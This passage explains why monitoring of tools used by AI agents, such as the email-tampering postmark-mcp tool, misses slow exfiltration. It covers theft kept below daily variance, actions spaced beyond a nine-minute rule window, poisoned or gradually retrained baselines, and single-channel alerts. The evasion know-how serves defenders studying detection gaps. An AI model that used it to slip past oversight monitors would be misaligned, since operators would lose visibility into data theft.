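Some thefts look just like normal work. None of the signals in the table would have exposed postmark-mcp, the tool that added a hidden recipient to emails.

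Slow theft is hard to spot even when a tool's output can be measured. Suppose a database tool returns 100,000 rows a day, and a hostile version copies 10 extra rows an hour. That adds 240 rows a day, or 0.24%, far less than the normal difference between a Monday and a Sunday. After a year, the thief has 87,600 rows. Adding up the totals over a longer period is of limited help because the stolen share stays at 0.24%. A decoy record that no legitimate query should return is more likely to expose the theft, as is a check that each answer contains only what the user asked for.

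Time windows leave a similar gap. Elastic's ancestry rule examines the last nine minutes each time it runs, so it never links two suspicious actions 20 minutes apart. Longer windows need more storage and processing, and group more unrelated events together.

A baseline can also be wrong from the start. If the tool was already stealing data while the operator recorded its normal behaviour, the baseline will include the theft. Axelsson warned that an attacker can also gradually teach a self-adjusting system to accept bad behaviour. Fixed baselines that somebody reviews at each new version are safer than ones that adjust themselves every night, but they need more upkeep.

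Monitors that cover only one type of activity miss whole attacks. Network alerts missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match with their alert data. The alerts also had limited ability to show how an attacker first took over a machine or what a careful attacker did there afterwards. Process and file records could fill some of that gap.

The absence of alerts doesn't mean very much either. In the example with one detector, about 999,000 calls a day raise no alert and only one of them is malicious, but that is mainly because nearly all calls were harmless to begin with. The one missed call could still be the one that copies a customer database. An operator can learn more by regularly running harmless imitations of an attack, such as a chart job that opens a shell or reads the fake key, and checking that the right person gets the alert.
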